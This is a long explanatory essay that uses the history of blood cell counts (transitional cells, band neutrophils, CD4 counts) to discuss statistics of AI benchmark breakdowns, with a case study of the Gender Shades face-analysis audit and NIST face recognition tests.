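Benchmarks have one large advantage over blood counts because two AI models can answer the same questions. If the set happens to be hard, both scores drop, and much of that effect cancels when a tester subtracts one score from the other. The two samples from the appendicitis patient contain different cells, so the chance errors of both counts go into the difference.

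Suppose one model gets 80 out of 100 questions right and another gets 70. Treating the scores as separate samples gives a standard error of 6.1 points for the difference, as in Barnett's example. Now suppose the tester compares the answers question by question and finds 15 that only the first model got right and 5 that only the second did. The standard error drops to 4.4 points, and the 10-point lead is now 2.3 standard errors, enough to pass the usual test. Pairing helps in this way only when the models tend to miss the same questions.

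Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates the noise in comparing two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For typical models that solve about half of them, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is 6 points without pairing and 4 with it. Also averaging each model's results over many attempts at every problem reduces it to between 1 and 2 points. One model must lead by 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing or averaging, but only by 2 to 4 points with both.

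Even paired comparisons need many questions. Miller calculates that a benchmark needs about 970 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, assuming that the models' scores are moderately correlated and that their answers don't vary at random. By the same calculation, a category of 50 questions could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more.

### False alarms from many categories

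Laboratories usually set the normal range of a blood test to include 95% of healthy people, so one healthy person in twenty will get an abnormal result on any given test. If a doctor orders 20 independent tests, a healthy person has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, chance of at least one abnormal result. Real blood values are partly linked, so the true figure is different, but a long report on a healthy person will often contain an abnormal result.

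The same thing happens with a long list of category scores for an AI model. MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark, covers 57 subjects. If a tester compares two equally good models on each subject, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, about three subjects on average will show a "significant" difference by chance. Correlations between subjects don't change this average, but they can make false alarms occur together.

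Comparing more models has the same effect, because four models make six pairs. For four equally good models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the chance of at least one false alarm as 26% if the six comparisons were independent and 19% in a simulation.

Searching for categories can multiply the number of comparisons. In one experiment in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), an AI agent looks for conditions under which an image model fails to complete symmetrical patterns of 22 kinds on 10 background colours. Testing all 220 combinations at the 5% level would produce an expected 11 false alarms if the model had no real weak spots.

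The simplest remedy is to require stronger evidence before flagging a subject. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of tests, so each of 57 subjects is tested at about 0.09% instead of 5%, which requires a difference of about 3.3 standard errors. Barnett's rule of three standard errors was nearly as strict and would produce a false alarm in only about one such table in seven. Stricter thresholds also miss more real weaknesses. With 100 questions and an expected accuracy of 80%, a subject would have to be 13 points off to be flagged, up from 8.

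The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of having any. A tester who flags 20 subjects with the limit set at 5% should expect about one to be a false alarm. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) notes that researchers often use the method for exploratory work, where they can follow up each lead. A benchmark tester can do this by writing new questions in the flagged subjects and testing again, much as a doctor repeats a blood test after an unexpected result.

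Correcting for multiple comparisons also affects rankings. *evalci* (2026) compared nine older models on MMLU's 14,042 questions and corrected for all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant, including one of 1.3 points. The error bars were calculated from published total scores, so a question-by-question comparison might have distinguished some of these models.

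### Sharing information between small categories

Corrections for many comparisons reduce false alarms, but they don't make individual scores more accurate. Statistical models can do that by using results from other categories. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends partial pooling, a compromise between treating every category separately, which is noisy, and assuming that they all have the same accuracy, which defeats the purpose of a breakdown.

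In a standard version, the estimate for a category is a weighted average of its own score and a prediction from the rest of the data:

estimate = γ × own score + (1 − γ) × prediction, where γ = σ²/(σ² + d)

Here σ² is the variance of the true accuracies around the prediction, and d is the squared standard error of the category's own score. The model changes a category's score less when the category has more questions. Suppose the categories average 80% and their true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. A category with a score of 60% on 25 questions has a standard error of 9.8 points, so γ is 0.21 and the estimate is 76%. If the 60% came from 400 questions, γ would be 0.81 and the estimate would be 64%.

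Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested such methods on the results of phi-4, a Microsoft model, for 9,324 questions of 34 types. Because they had all the results, they knew the model's true accuracy on each type. They repeatedly drew a random tenth of the questions, about 27 per type, and estimated the accuracy on each type from the sample. Using only each type's own score gave a typical error of 8.2 points. The best method reduced this to 5.9, roughly the gain from doubling the number of sampled questions.

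But pooling alone barely helped. Most of the improvement came from extra information, especially the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly. Grouping related task types also helped. A tester should therefore expect a smaller improvement on a new benchmark with no past results.

Keller and colleagues apply a related method, the generalized linear mixed model, to 22 AI models on three benchmarks. It jointly estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. According to NIST's summary, the method gave narrower error bars for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did, but it requires more assumptions. According to Future Ethics' *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, the report recommends the method for fairly small benchmarks and tests of many models, among other cases.

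The method can also separate two kinds of variation that an average hides. A group of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about tables of penguins and the other about logical fallacies. On the penguin task, the models were more consistent when asked the same question again, but their success varied more between questions. A user could reduce errors on the fallacy task by asking several times and taking the most common answer, at least where the model is usually right. This would help less on the penguin task, where more of the errors come from particular questions that the models consistently get wrong.

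Partial pooling can make a dangerous weakness look much milder than it is. In the example above, it turns a score of 60% into an estimate of 76%. That is a sensible guess if the category resembles the others, but not if the model is unusually bad in that one small area. Publishing the original score and the number of questions beside the estimate would let readers see how much of the 76% came from other categories.

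## Blood cell categories that did not hold: transitional cells, bands and lymphocytes

Larger samples and better statistics make a count more precise, but they can't fix a badly drawn category, and the blood count has had several. Since Ehrlich's time, haematologists have abandoned one of his white cell types, argued for decades about whether to count young neutrophils separately, and discovered that lymphocytes include cells with different functions.

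### Transitional cells

Ehrlich's "transitional" cells seemed to be halfway between large mononuclear cells and neutrophils. The notch in the nucleus looked like the start of the S or Z shape of a neutrophil's nucleus. The nucleus took up dye more strongly than that of a large mononuclear cell, and the cell seemed to contain a few neutrophil granules. Ehrlich inferred that large mononuclear cells turned into transitional cells in the bloodstream and then into neutrophils, although he thought most neutrophils came fully formed from the bone marrow.

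The cells on a dried film are dead, so nobody could watch one type change into another. Observers had to guess the sequence by lining up cells that looked similar, and the German haematologist Artur Pappenheim lined them up differently. Pappenheim (1912), in *Atlas der menschlichen Blutzellen*, described blood from a child with intestinal worms. The stain showed the neutrophils' granules very clearly, but a transitional cell in the same blood had none. He suspected that colleagues who had reported a few granules in transitional cells were looking at immature marrow cells. He considered transitional cells to be old monocytes, and traced neutrophils instead to small marrow cells whose nucleus stretches into a rod, bends and then narrows to threads between segments.

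A year later, a German paper reported a leukaemia with "true transitional forms". Garrison and colleagues list it as a report of monocytic leukaemia, and its title links the disease to the independence of these cells as a type. This is weaker evidence for their independence than Neusser's blisters, because myelocytes also fill the blood in one kind of leukaemia, and they are a stage in the development of neutrophils.

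Pappenheim's reassignment has lasted. Yona and Gordon (2015), in *From the Reticuloendothelial to Mononuclear Phagocyte System*, identify Ehrlich's large mononuclear cells with indented nuclei as monocytes. An indented nucleus turned out to be normal for these cells. Zini, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *ICSH Recommendations for Monocyte Cell Lineage Morphologic Identification*, describe a 1981 classification in which fewer than a fifth of the monocytes in healthy blood have a round or squarish nucleus, and the rest have one shaped like a horseshoe or divided into coarse lobes. Ehrlich was right that monocytes and neutrophils are related, but one does not turn into the other. Both develop from a shared ancestor in the marrow.

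While the old theory lasted, doctors disagreed about how many transitional cells healthy blood contains. Sidney R. Miller compared published normal values in the Johns Hopkins hospital bulletin in 1914, and a Buffalo medical journal reprinted his comparison after Von Oefele's *The Thermal Waters of the Eastern Half of the United States* (1915). Wood put transitional cells at 2 to 4% of white cells, while Bunting put them at 6 to 8%, so a patient with 5% had too many according to Wood and too few according to Bunting. Most of the other authorities avoided the problem by giving a single figure for transitional and large mononuclear cells together.

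Combining the two classes would not have removed all the disagreement. Miller counted 2 to 4% transitional cells in 50 students, the same as Wood, but about 8% large mononuclear cells, compared with Wood's 1%. The combined class would therefore have been 10 to 12% for Miller and 3 to 5% for Wood. The stain also affected the counts, as Miller found slightly fewer transitional cells with Ehrlich's stain, which showed granules well and nuclei badly.

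*Hæmatology—VII* (1910), a lesson for beginners in *The Hospital*, mentioned that some doctors already counted transitional cells as large mononuclear cells. It recommended keeping the separate name anyway, because "they can afterwards be easily included in any other group". This was good advice, because a doctor with separate counts could add the transitional cells to the monocytes once haematologists gave up the theory. Splitting a combined count would have meant recounting the cells on the slides.

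Some labels for AI errors also include a theory. Testers who call a wrong answer a "careless slip" assume the model could have got it right, much as those who called a cell "transitional" assumed it was becoming a neutrophil. If testers also record what they can see, such as correct working followed by a wrong total, they can still use the data if they later drop the theory.

### From 81 classes to two

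Band neutrophils, unlike transitional cells, do develop into another type of cell. As a neutrophil matures, its round nucleus becomes dented, then curves into a band, and finally narrows in places to form two to five lobes joined by fine threads. Haematologists call the mature cell a segmented neutrophil. The change is gradual, so any line between a band and a segmented cell is partly a matter of choice.

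In 1904 and 1905, the German doctor Josef Arneth sorted neutrophils by the number of segments in the nucleus, then subdivided these classes, along with the lymphocytes and monocytes, until he had 81 classes (Mullin and Large, 1931, *The Filament-Nonfilament Count*). He discovered that young neutrophils become more common during an infection, and he called this a "shift to the left". Infection uses up mature cells faster than the marrow can replace them, so the marrow releases immature ones.

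Arneth's count was too slow and complicated for everyday use. In 1920 Victor Schilling, who had co-written the 1913 leukaemia paper, reduced the neutrophil classes to four, including the band form, and a count then took five minutes. Ten years later Farley, St. Clair and Reisinger reduced them to two, neutrophils with a filament between segments and neutrophils without one. Both changes were meant to save time, which is a separate matter from whether two laboratories would put the same cell in the same class.

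Under the filament rule, a neutrophil is segmented if a thin filament joins two or more lobes of its nucleus, and it is a band if there is no filament. Titus (2023), in a feature for the pathologists' magazine *CAP TODAY*, reported why the rule is hard to apply. A nucleus that is about to divide into lobes has constrictions, and the observer has to decide whether a constriction is thin enough to be a filament. The nucleus can also kink or fold, which makes the decision harder. *Elevated band count in the pediatric patient* (2025), a review of the evidence in children, adds that a true filament contains no visible chromatin, the stained material of the nucleus. If an observer can see chromatin between the two edges of a narrow bridge, the cell is still a band, but the bridge may be close to the limit of what an observer can see.

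### One smear, from 0% to 50% bands

The College of American Pathologists' testing programme sends the same material to thousands of laboratories and compares their answers. Its experts had advised against separate band counts for decades, but Vergara-Lluri, Kovach and colleagues (2023) reported in *Significant Variability in the Identification and Reporting of Band Neutrophils* that most laboratories surveyed still made them. Of the 5,268 laboratories that reported manual differential counts, 4,554 (86.4%) reported bands, whereas the experts had expected few to do so. Only 73% of the laboratories that answered a question about normal ranges gave one for bands, so many doctors received a band count without a normal range to compare it with.

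The laboratories then classified 12 cells that experts had chosen in advance, a mixture of segmented neutrophils, bands and the slightly younger metamyelocytes. Between 78.0 and 98.3% of laboratories correctly identified the easy bands, but only 3.1 to 39.0% correctly identified the moderate and difficult ones. The usual mistake was to call them segmented neutrophils. When as few as 3% of laboratories agree with the official answer, "correct" means little more than agreeing with the experts who chose the cells.

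The final task was a 100-cell differential count on a digitised blood smear from a sick newborn. At least one laboratory reported no bands and another reported 50%. The laboratories' coefficient of variation (the spread of the answers divided by their mean) was 55.8%. The college's own committee members agreed more closely, but their coefficient was still 32.9%. When the researchers combined bands and segmented neutrophils, the figures fell to 6.2% for the laboratories and 5.0% for the committee.

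Part of this improvement arises because neutrophils as a whole are more numerous than bands, and dividing by a larger mean gives a smaller coefficient. If the average answer was 20% bands and 70% neutrophils of both kinds, the spread fell from about 11 percentage points to about 4, which is a large improvement but not a ninefold one. Barnett's formula can separate chance from disagreement. If laboratories picked their 100 cells independently, chance alone would produce a spread of 4.0 points for bands and 4.6 for all neutrophils. On these assumptions, the band counts varied nearly three times as much as chance would explain, while the combined counts varied no more than chance.

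The survey gave little reason to expect much from better training. Large and small laboratories did equally badly, as did academic and community ones, and specialist staff did not consistently do better. CAP TODAY's *To and fro on band count reporting and clinical utility* (2010) reports that the college had already tried a stricter, uniform definition of bands in the early 1990s, and laboratories still identified them inconsistently.

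### The case for counting bands

Doctors have had reasons to value band counts. Mullin and Large followed about thirty patients with acute infections at an Ohio hospital and recorded each patient's highest percentage of neutrophils without filaments. In 15 healthy adults, this percentage ranged from 8 to 16%. Eight of the nine patients who died had reached at least 50%. One day before doctors noticed pneumonia in one fatal case, the percentage rose by seven points, while the differential and the total count did not change.

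That is suggestive, but the series was small, and some patients with percentages above 50% survived. Syphilis patients at the hospital whom doctors had infected with malaria as a treatment also had percentages of 70 to 80%, and none of these patients died.

Later studies of adults are consistent with the fatal cases. *Elevated band count in the pediatric patient* cites research linking a band count above 10% with bacteria in the blood and progression to septic shock, a dangerous drop in blood pressure caused by infection. Another study found that adults with at least 20% bands were five times as likely to die. In 1991, a conference of specialists made a band count above 10% one of the criteria for sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection.

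The case for abolishing the count is weakest for newborns. Infants under three months may have a serious infection without the usual symptoms or a raised white cell count, so doctors have fewer signs to go on. Many specialists in newborn care divide the number of immature neutrophils by the total number of neutrophils and treat a ratio above 0.2 as a warning. A common alternative, C-reactive protein, usually rises only six to eight hours after symptoms begin. A doctor who has to decide at once whether to give antibiotics may reasonably prefer the ratio, even though it is unreliable and C-reactive protein is the better sign.

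But the ratio uses the same disputed cells. If neutrophils make up 70% of a baby's white cells, a ratio of 0.2 means 14% immature neutrophils, and the answers for the college's newborn smear ranged from well below that to well above it. *CAP TODAY* adds that the cut-off of 0.2 is somewhat arbitrary and overlaps with the normal range. Some scoring systems that include bands predict infection fairly well, but they also include the total white cell and neutrophil counts, and nobody had shown how much the bands contributed.

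The evidence in older children is weak. In a study of 102 patients aged from two months to 18 years with more than 20% bands, none died and only one had bacteria in a blood culture. In another study, about a quarter of 419 young children with viral infections and no bacterial infection had more than 10% bands. The count can also do harm. Children with a known viral infection were more likely to receive antibiotics and to stay in hospital if their band count was high.

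Joanne Cornbleet concluded in *Clinical utility of the band count* (2002) that the total white cell count and the automated neutrophil count were better tests than the band count for adults, and she thought the same was true for most children. A band count could predict severe infection and still be unnecessary, because patients with more bands usually have more neutrophils in total.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Random disagreement among observers tends to weaken any link between a count and later illness, so the link found in the adult studies suggests that young neutrophils carry information about infection. But a doctor treating one patient has only one count from one laboratory. A cut-off that works in a hospital where a few people read all the slides in the same way may fail elsewhere, even if the original study was sound. The case for dropping the count is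 therefore strong for adults, who have a better test, but for newborns it depends on finding a better test that is as fast as the count.

### Merging bands with segmented neutrophils

The college recommends counting bands and segmented neutrophils together. A disputed cell then goes into the same class whether or not the observer sees a filament.

Merging can also correct a misleading number. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston used to leave bands out of its absolute neutrophil count, so some patients falsely appeared to be short of neutrophils. For example, if a patient had 1,500 segmented neutrophils and 1,000 bands per microlitre, the true count was 2,500, but the hospital would have reported 1,500, which is below the usual lower limit of about 1,700. Doctors who saw a normal white cell count beside a low neutrophil count could order needless further tests.

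The hospital announced the change in a message to staff. Olga Pozdnyakova, the pathologist who made the change, said "No one has noticed", apart from occasional emails and continued requests for band counts from specialists in newborn care. Other hospitals have made the same change more recently. UCHealth's *Discontinuation of Reporting Bands Separately from Segmented Neutrophils* (2025) set 30 September 2025 as the date for its laboratories to combine the two. Habit may explain much of the delay elsewhere, since most laboratories in the college's survey counted bands in every manual differential, whether or not a doctor had asked.

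Merging categories does not always improve agreement, however. In its classification of blood cancers, the World Health Organization told laboratories to count promonocytes, which are immature monocytes from the marrow, together with blasts in acute monocytic leukaemia. Zini and colleagues report that observers then disagreed more about the number of blasts, probably because promonocytes are hard to tell from ordinary monocytes. This matters because the diagnosis of acute leukaemia depends on whether blasts reach 20%. Counting promonocytes with blasts made the diagnosis depend on a difficult distinction, whereas merging bands had stopped one from affecting the result.

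The same test applies to grades of AI error. Suppose two people sort 100 wrong answers into minor, moderate and serious mistakes. They agree on which 20 are serious, but one calls 50 of the remaining 80 minor and the other only 25. A tester could report 80 lesser mistakes and 20 serious ones with much more confidence than three separate figures. If the graders disagreed mainly about which mistakes were serious, combining minor and moderate would not help. A user who needs to tell minor mistakes from moderate ones would, like a doctor with a sick newborn, need a better way to measure the difference.

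### Lymphocytes and CD4 counts

A typical lymphocyte could be recognised without looking closely for a filament, but the category includes T cells, B cells and natural killer cells, most of which look alike under an ordinary stain. Laboratories treated lymphocytes as a single type for decades.

An experiment on chickens helped establish the difference between T and B cells. In 1965 the American immunologist Max Cooper and two colleagues removed either the thymus or the bursa, an organ near the end of the gut, from newly hatched chicks. They then irradiated the birds to destroy lymphocytes that had already formed. Chicks without a bursa could not make antibodies, although they still had many lymphocytes. Chicks without a thymus had few lymphocytes and rejected skin grafts poorly, but still had antibodies in their blood. Immunologists later named the two kinds of cell after these organs. Humans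 have no bursa, and their B cells develop in the bone marrow.

The chick experiments revealed that lymphocytes were a mixture because each procedure affected one kind of cell much more than the other. Neusser's blisters had separated eosinophils from neutrophils in much the same way. Asking more observers to classify lymphocytes would not have revealed the mixture, because people can agree perfectly on a category that contains two different things. Likewise, if giving a model a calculator raises its arithmetic score but leaves its proof score unchanged, a single accuracy for "mathematics" hides a useful distinction. Medical image labels can have the same problem when one label covers several forms of a disease.

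Monoclonal antibodies, available from the late 1970s, made it possible for laboratories to report T and B cells routinely. These are identical antibodies that all bind to the same target. A technician attaches a fluorescent dye to the antibody and mixes it with blood. A flow cytometer then passes the cells one at a time through a laser beam and counts those that glow. Ehrlich also used dyes that bind to particular parts of a cell, but antibodies bind far more selectively.

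The new antibodies also separated T cells into types. Helper T cells, which coordinate other immune cells, carry a protein called CD4. Most of the T cells that kill infected cells carry CD8 instead. In 1981, before anyone had identified HIV, doctors in Los Angeles examined four men with a rare form of pneumonia and found that helper T cells had almost disappeared from their blood. The men also had too few lymphocytes overall, so an ordinary differential count would have shown that something was wrong, but not which cells were missing.

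HIV uses the CD4 protein to enter cells, and over several years an untreated infection destroys most of the cells that carry it. Healthy adults usually have between about 500 and 1,500 CD4 cells per microlitre. A traditional way to calculate the number adds one more step to the formula for an absolute count:

CD4 count = total count × lymphocyte share × CD4 share of lymphocytes

Two more invented patients show what the extra step can reveal.

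| Patient | Total count per microlitre | Lymphocyte share | Lymphocytes per microlitre | CD4 share of lymphocytes | CD4 count per microlitre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 6,000 | 30% | 1,800 | 45% | 810 |
| E | 6,000 | 30% | 1,800 | 10% | 180 |

The two patients have identical differential counts, but patient E's CD4 count is below 200. Below that level, Pneumocystis pneumonia, the disease the four men in Los Angeles had, becomes a serious danger, and doctors prescribe antibiotics to prevent it. In the United States, a CD4 count below 200 in someone with HIV has also been enough for an AIDS diagnosis since 1993.

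The lymphocyte count can stay normal because CD8 cells often multiply as CD4 cells disappear. For much of an untreated infection, the total number of T cells changes little. Patient B's total white cell count looked normal for the same reason.

The older count was still of some use. Flow cytometers are expensive, and in the early 2000s the World Health Organization allowed doctors without access to CD4 tests to substitute a lymphocyte count of 1,200 or less in patients who had symptoms. It warned against relying on this count in people without symptoms. Patient E's count of 1,800 would have been too high to qualify.

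For years the CD4 count also determined when patients began treatment for HIV. In 2015 the World Health Organization recommended treatment for everyone with HIV, whatever their count, after a trial of about 4,700 people whose counts were still above 500. Those who started treatment immediately had fewer than half as many serious illnesses and deaths as those who waited until their count fell to 350 or they developed AIDS. Doctors still use the count to find patients like E, who need protection against other infections while the treatment takes effect.

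## Face analysis accuracy by skin type and gender

In 2018 two researchers grouped people by both skin type and gender and found a difference in the accuracy of face analysis software that broader groups had hidden. Similarly, patients D and E seemed alike until a laboratory divided their lymphocytes into smaller groups.

### Error rates for four groups

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled faces in photographs as male or female. None of the companies' documentation included results on a standard test.

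Existing sets of test photographs contained few women with darker skin. They made up 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 7.4% of those in Adience, another benchmark. A caption in the paper attributes the 4.4% figure to Adience, and some later accounts also swap the figures, but the paper's totals for people with darker skin match only the figures given here.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had many women in parliament, and most of their people had skin near the lighter or darker end of the range. The tests took place in April and May 2017.

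| Group | Share of people (%) | Microsoft error (%) | Face++ error (%) | IBM error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 44.6 | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 55.4 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker skin | 46.4 | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter skin | 53.6 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3 | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
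| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The three programs were 88 to 94% accurate overall, but two of them misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women, and the other misclassified about a fifth. All three misclassified fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. This gap is too large to be due to chance, because with about 270 darker-skinned women the standard error is only about 3 points.

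Under the paper's definition, the error rate for women would be the share of faces labelled female that were really male. But its other figures are consistent only if the rate is the share of women whom the program labelled male, which is how most readers have understood it.

Splitting the results by skin type or gender alone would have missed much of the problem. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people, but the error rate was 0.7% for the men and 34.5% for the women. The effects of skin type and gender also did not simply add up. IBM's program had an error rate of 0.3% for lighter-skinned men. The rate was 6.8 points higher for lighter-skinned women and 11.7 points higher for darker-skinned men. Adding both differences to the 0.3% predicts a rate of 18.8% for darker-skinned women, but the actual rate was 34.7%.

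The overall score also depended on the mix of people in the photographs. If the mix had matched IJB-A's and the four error rates had stayed the same, IBM's overall error would have been about 5% instead of 12%.

Image quality was another possible explanation, since the European portraits tended to be sharper and less varied in pose than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this using only the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent and included both lighter and darker skin. Error rates for darker-skinned women ranged from 23.8 to 36.0%, and no other group's rate exceeded 5.7%. Only about 27 of the portraits showed lighter-skinned women, but the gap was again far too large to be due to chance. Skin colour itself may still not have been the cause, because the programs' training photographs may have included too few faces with similar features or styles of dress and hair.

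### Labelling gender and skin type

The three programs offered only two gender labels, and the companies did not explain whether these meant gender identity or biological sex. Buolamwini and Gebru had to use the same two labels, which they assigned from each politician's name, title and appearance. A benchmark with only these labels cannot measure how well a program works for people who are neither men nor women.

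"Gender Shades" classified skin using the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types from lightest to darkest and helps dermatologists judge the risk of skin cancer. The paper used skin type instead of race because skin colour varies widely within a racial category, and racial categories differ between countries. Three people, including the two authors, labelled the portraits, and a dermatologist decided the final skin types.

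Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged weaknesses in the Fitzpatrick scale. Three of its six types can apply to people whom others see as white, which leaves only coarse distinctions for much of the world's population. A proper assessment also uses a questionnaire and an instrument that measures skin colour, but the labellers had only photographs.

Gender Shades merged the three lightest skin types into "lighter" and the three darkest into "darker" to limit the effect of labels that were one type off. Merging bands with segmented neutrophils works the same way. A disagreement between types V and VI no longer matters, although one between III and IV still does. Choosing countries from the two ends of the skin-type range probably kept such borderline cases rare, but the results therefore provide little evidence about people in the middle.

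### Choosing groups and collecting photographs

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) examines the choices behind tests like this one. A tester must first decide whether to group people by social categories, such as race and gender, or by visible properties, such as skin tone and hairstyle. Social categories matter because people suffer discrimination based on them, but assigning people to these categories can be difficult and intrusive. Visible properties avoid some of this difficulty, unless the tester treats them as a stand-in for race or gender.

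Testers must also choose who assigns the labels. People can describe themselves, which matters most when official documents have their gender wrong, but testers often can't contact the people in a set of photographs. Guessing from appearance can lead to mistakes and can stigmatise people by implying that all members of a group look alike.

The source of the data affects both of these choices. Reusing an existing benchmark takes little time or money, but it may contain too few people from the groups of interest, as IJB-A and Adience did. Testers who gather photographs from the web can choose the groups, but usually don't have the consent of the people pictured. Records from a system's everyday use reflect real conditions but often lack labels. Testers who collect new photographs directly from people have the most control and can ask for consent and pay them, but this takes the most time and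 money.

Collecting the data can do harm even if the test is accurate. Barocas and colleagues point out that others may misuse a labelled set of faces, and that recruiting more people from disadvantaged groups burdens them further. Some people may not want the test at all, particularly if they see face recognition as a threat however well it works. A person whose portrait ends up in a benchmark may also get nothing from it, unlike most patients who give blood for a differential count.

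Testers also have to deal with other things that affect accuracy. If they use only photographs of people without glasses, glasses can't distort the comparison, but the test will miss a program that fails mainly on women who wear them. *Gender Shades* used portraits with fairly constant lighting and poses but did not account for age, hairstyle or glasses. Barocas and colleagues consider most well-known tests of this kind exploratory, meaning that the tests find differences worth investigating but don't rule out other causes.

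### How the companies responded

The three companies received the results in December 2017, before publication in February 2018, and all released new versions of their programs within about seven months. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) used the same portraits in August 2018 to test these versions, as well as programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered.

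| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 (%) | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |

The three original companies also cut their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 points and did no worse on lighter-skinned men, so they made the improvement without becoming less accurate for another group.

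Publishing the results probably caused much of the improvement, though this is harder to show. The Amazon and Kairos programs are a weak comparison group because nobody knows how well they worked in 2017. But Microsoft and IBM both referred to the study when they announced their updates, and all three companies improved most on the group for which they had done worst.

The comparison with blood fails here because developers react to published categories. They can make a program better for everyone in a category, or they can fit it to the test, so that the score improves more than the program does. A doctor may change a patient's treatment after seeing a differential count, but publishing a category for neutrophils does not change the cells.

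The companies did not have the researchers' set of portraits before the second test, so they are less likely to have fitted their programs directly to those images. However, the researchers had described in their paper how to assemble a similar set from parliamentary websites. Raji and Buolamwini accepted that the new programs might have been fitted to the benchmark and suggested testing them on a different balanced set. Portraits from countries not used in the first paper would be a good choice.

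A company's method of calculation can also improve its published figure. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the benchmark, about a fifth of the independent figure, but it counted only answers in which its program was at least 99% confident. The independent figure is more relevant to a user who needs an answer for every face.

To address the weaknesses the study found, IBM built a dataset called Diversity in Faces from photographs on Flickr. The photographers had released the pictures under open licences, but the people in them had not consented to their use in face recognition. In June 2020, after widespread protests for racial equality in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market, and Microsoft and Amazon paused sales to the police.

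### Face recognition in 2025 and 2026

Labelling a face as male or female is a different task from recognising a person, and a program that improves at one does not necessarily improve at the other. According to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of ‘bias’ in facial biometrics*, NIST advised caution in 2019 about drawing conclusions from studies such as Buolamwini's. But NIST's own tests of recognition programs also found large differences between groups.

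A face recognition program turns each of two photographs into a list of numbers, calculates how similar the lists are and reports a match if the similarity reaches a threshold. It can wrongly match two different people or miss a match between two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer and missed matches more common.

In 2019 NIST found that false match rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than three. Large differences were not inevitable. According to a NIST (2019) press release, the programs with the smallest differences between groups when searching a database of police photographs were also among the most accurate.

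In September 2026, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the differences persisted in the latest tests. In the talk *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) gave figures for one program that used the same threshold for everyone. Among men aged 20 to 35, its false match rate reached 1 in 24,000 for pairs from Eastern Europe and 1 in 1,550 for pairs from West Africa.

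The difference matters more when a program searches a database, because each comparison is another chance for a false match. If a program compares a face with 1,000 others and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is about 4% at the East European rate and 48% at the West African one. Some programs search in a more complicated way, so NIST measures their errors directly. In one of Grother's examples, about one search in 1,300 produced a false match for East European men, compared with one in 16 for East Asian women.

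By March 2026, police in the United States had wrongly arrested at least nine people after mistaken face recognition matches, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

Separating the two kinds of error also helps developers choose a remedy. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page with tables from March 2025, explains that missed matches depend heavily on the photograph. Poor lighting can make them more common for people with dark skin, and a badly adjusted camera can do the same for very tall or short people. False matches can differ between groups even in excellent photographs, for instance because the program was trained on too few faces from one group, so better cameras would do little to reduce them.

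The size of a gap between groups depends on how a tester measures it. Suppose one program has error rates of 1% and 3% for two groups, and another has rates of 10% and 15%. The first has the smaller difference, 2 percentage points against 5, but the larger ratio, 3 against 1.5. NIST publishes several measures side by side. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, reported research that found no single measure reliable enough to assess demographic bias. If testers publish each group's error rate, readers can calculate whichever measure suits their purpose.

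### When a gap misleads

A real gap in accuracy between groups may have a cause other than the trait used to define them. In its 2019 tests, NIST found more missed matches for Asian people than for Black or white people, but noted that more time might have passed between the two photographs of each Asian person. Faces change with age, so this alone could have made their photographs harder to match.

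Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, showed that even the best possible model can be less accurate for one group than another. They studied models that predict an outcome, such as whether a patient has a disease. In an invented example, the best possible model is right for 95% of patients with clear symptoms and 60% of those with unclear ones, whichever group they belong to. If 80% of group A but only 40% of group B have clear symptoms, the overall accuracies are:

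group A: 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88%

group B: 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 60 = 74%

The 14-point gap comes entirely from the mix of symptoms. To test for this, Pfohl and colleagues recommend giving the whole population the same mix as the group and comparing the results:

T = the group's accuracy − the accuracy of the reweighted population

With group B's mix of symptoms, the population's accuracy is also 74%, so T is zero and symptoms explain the gap. If T were not zero, the tester would have to look for another cause.

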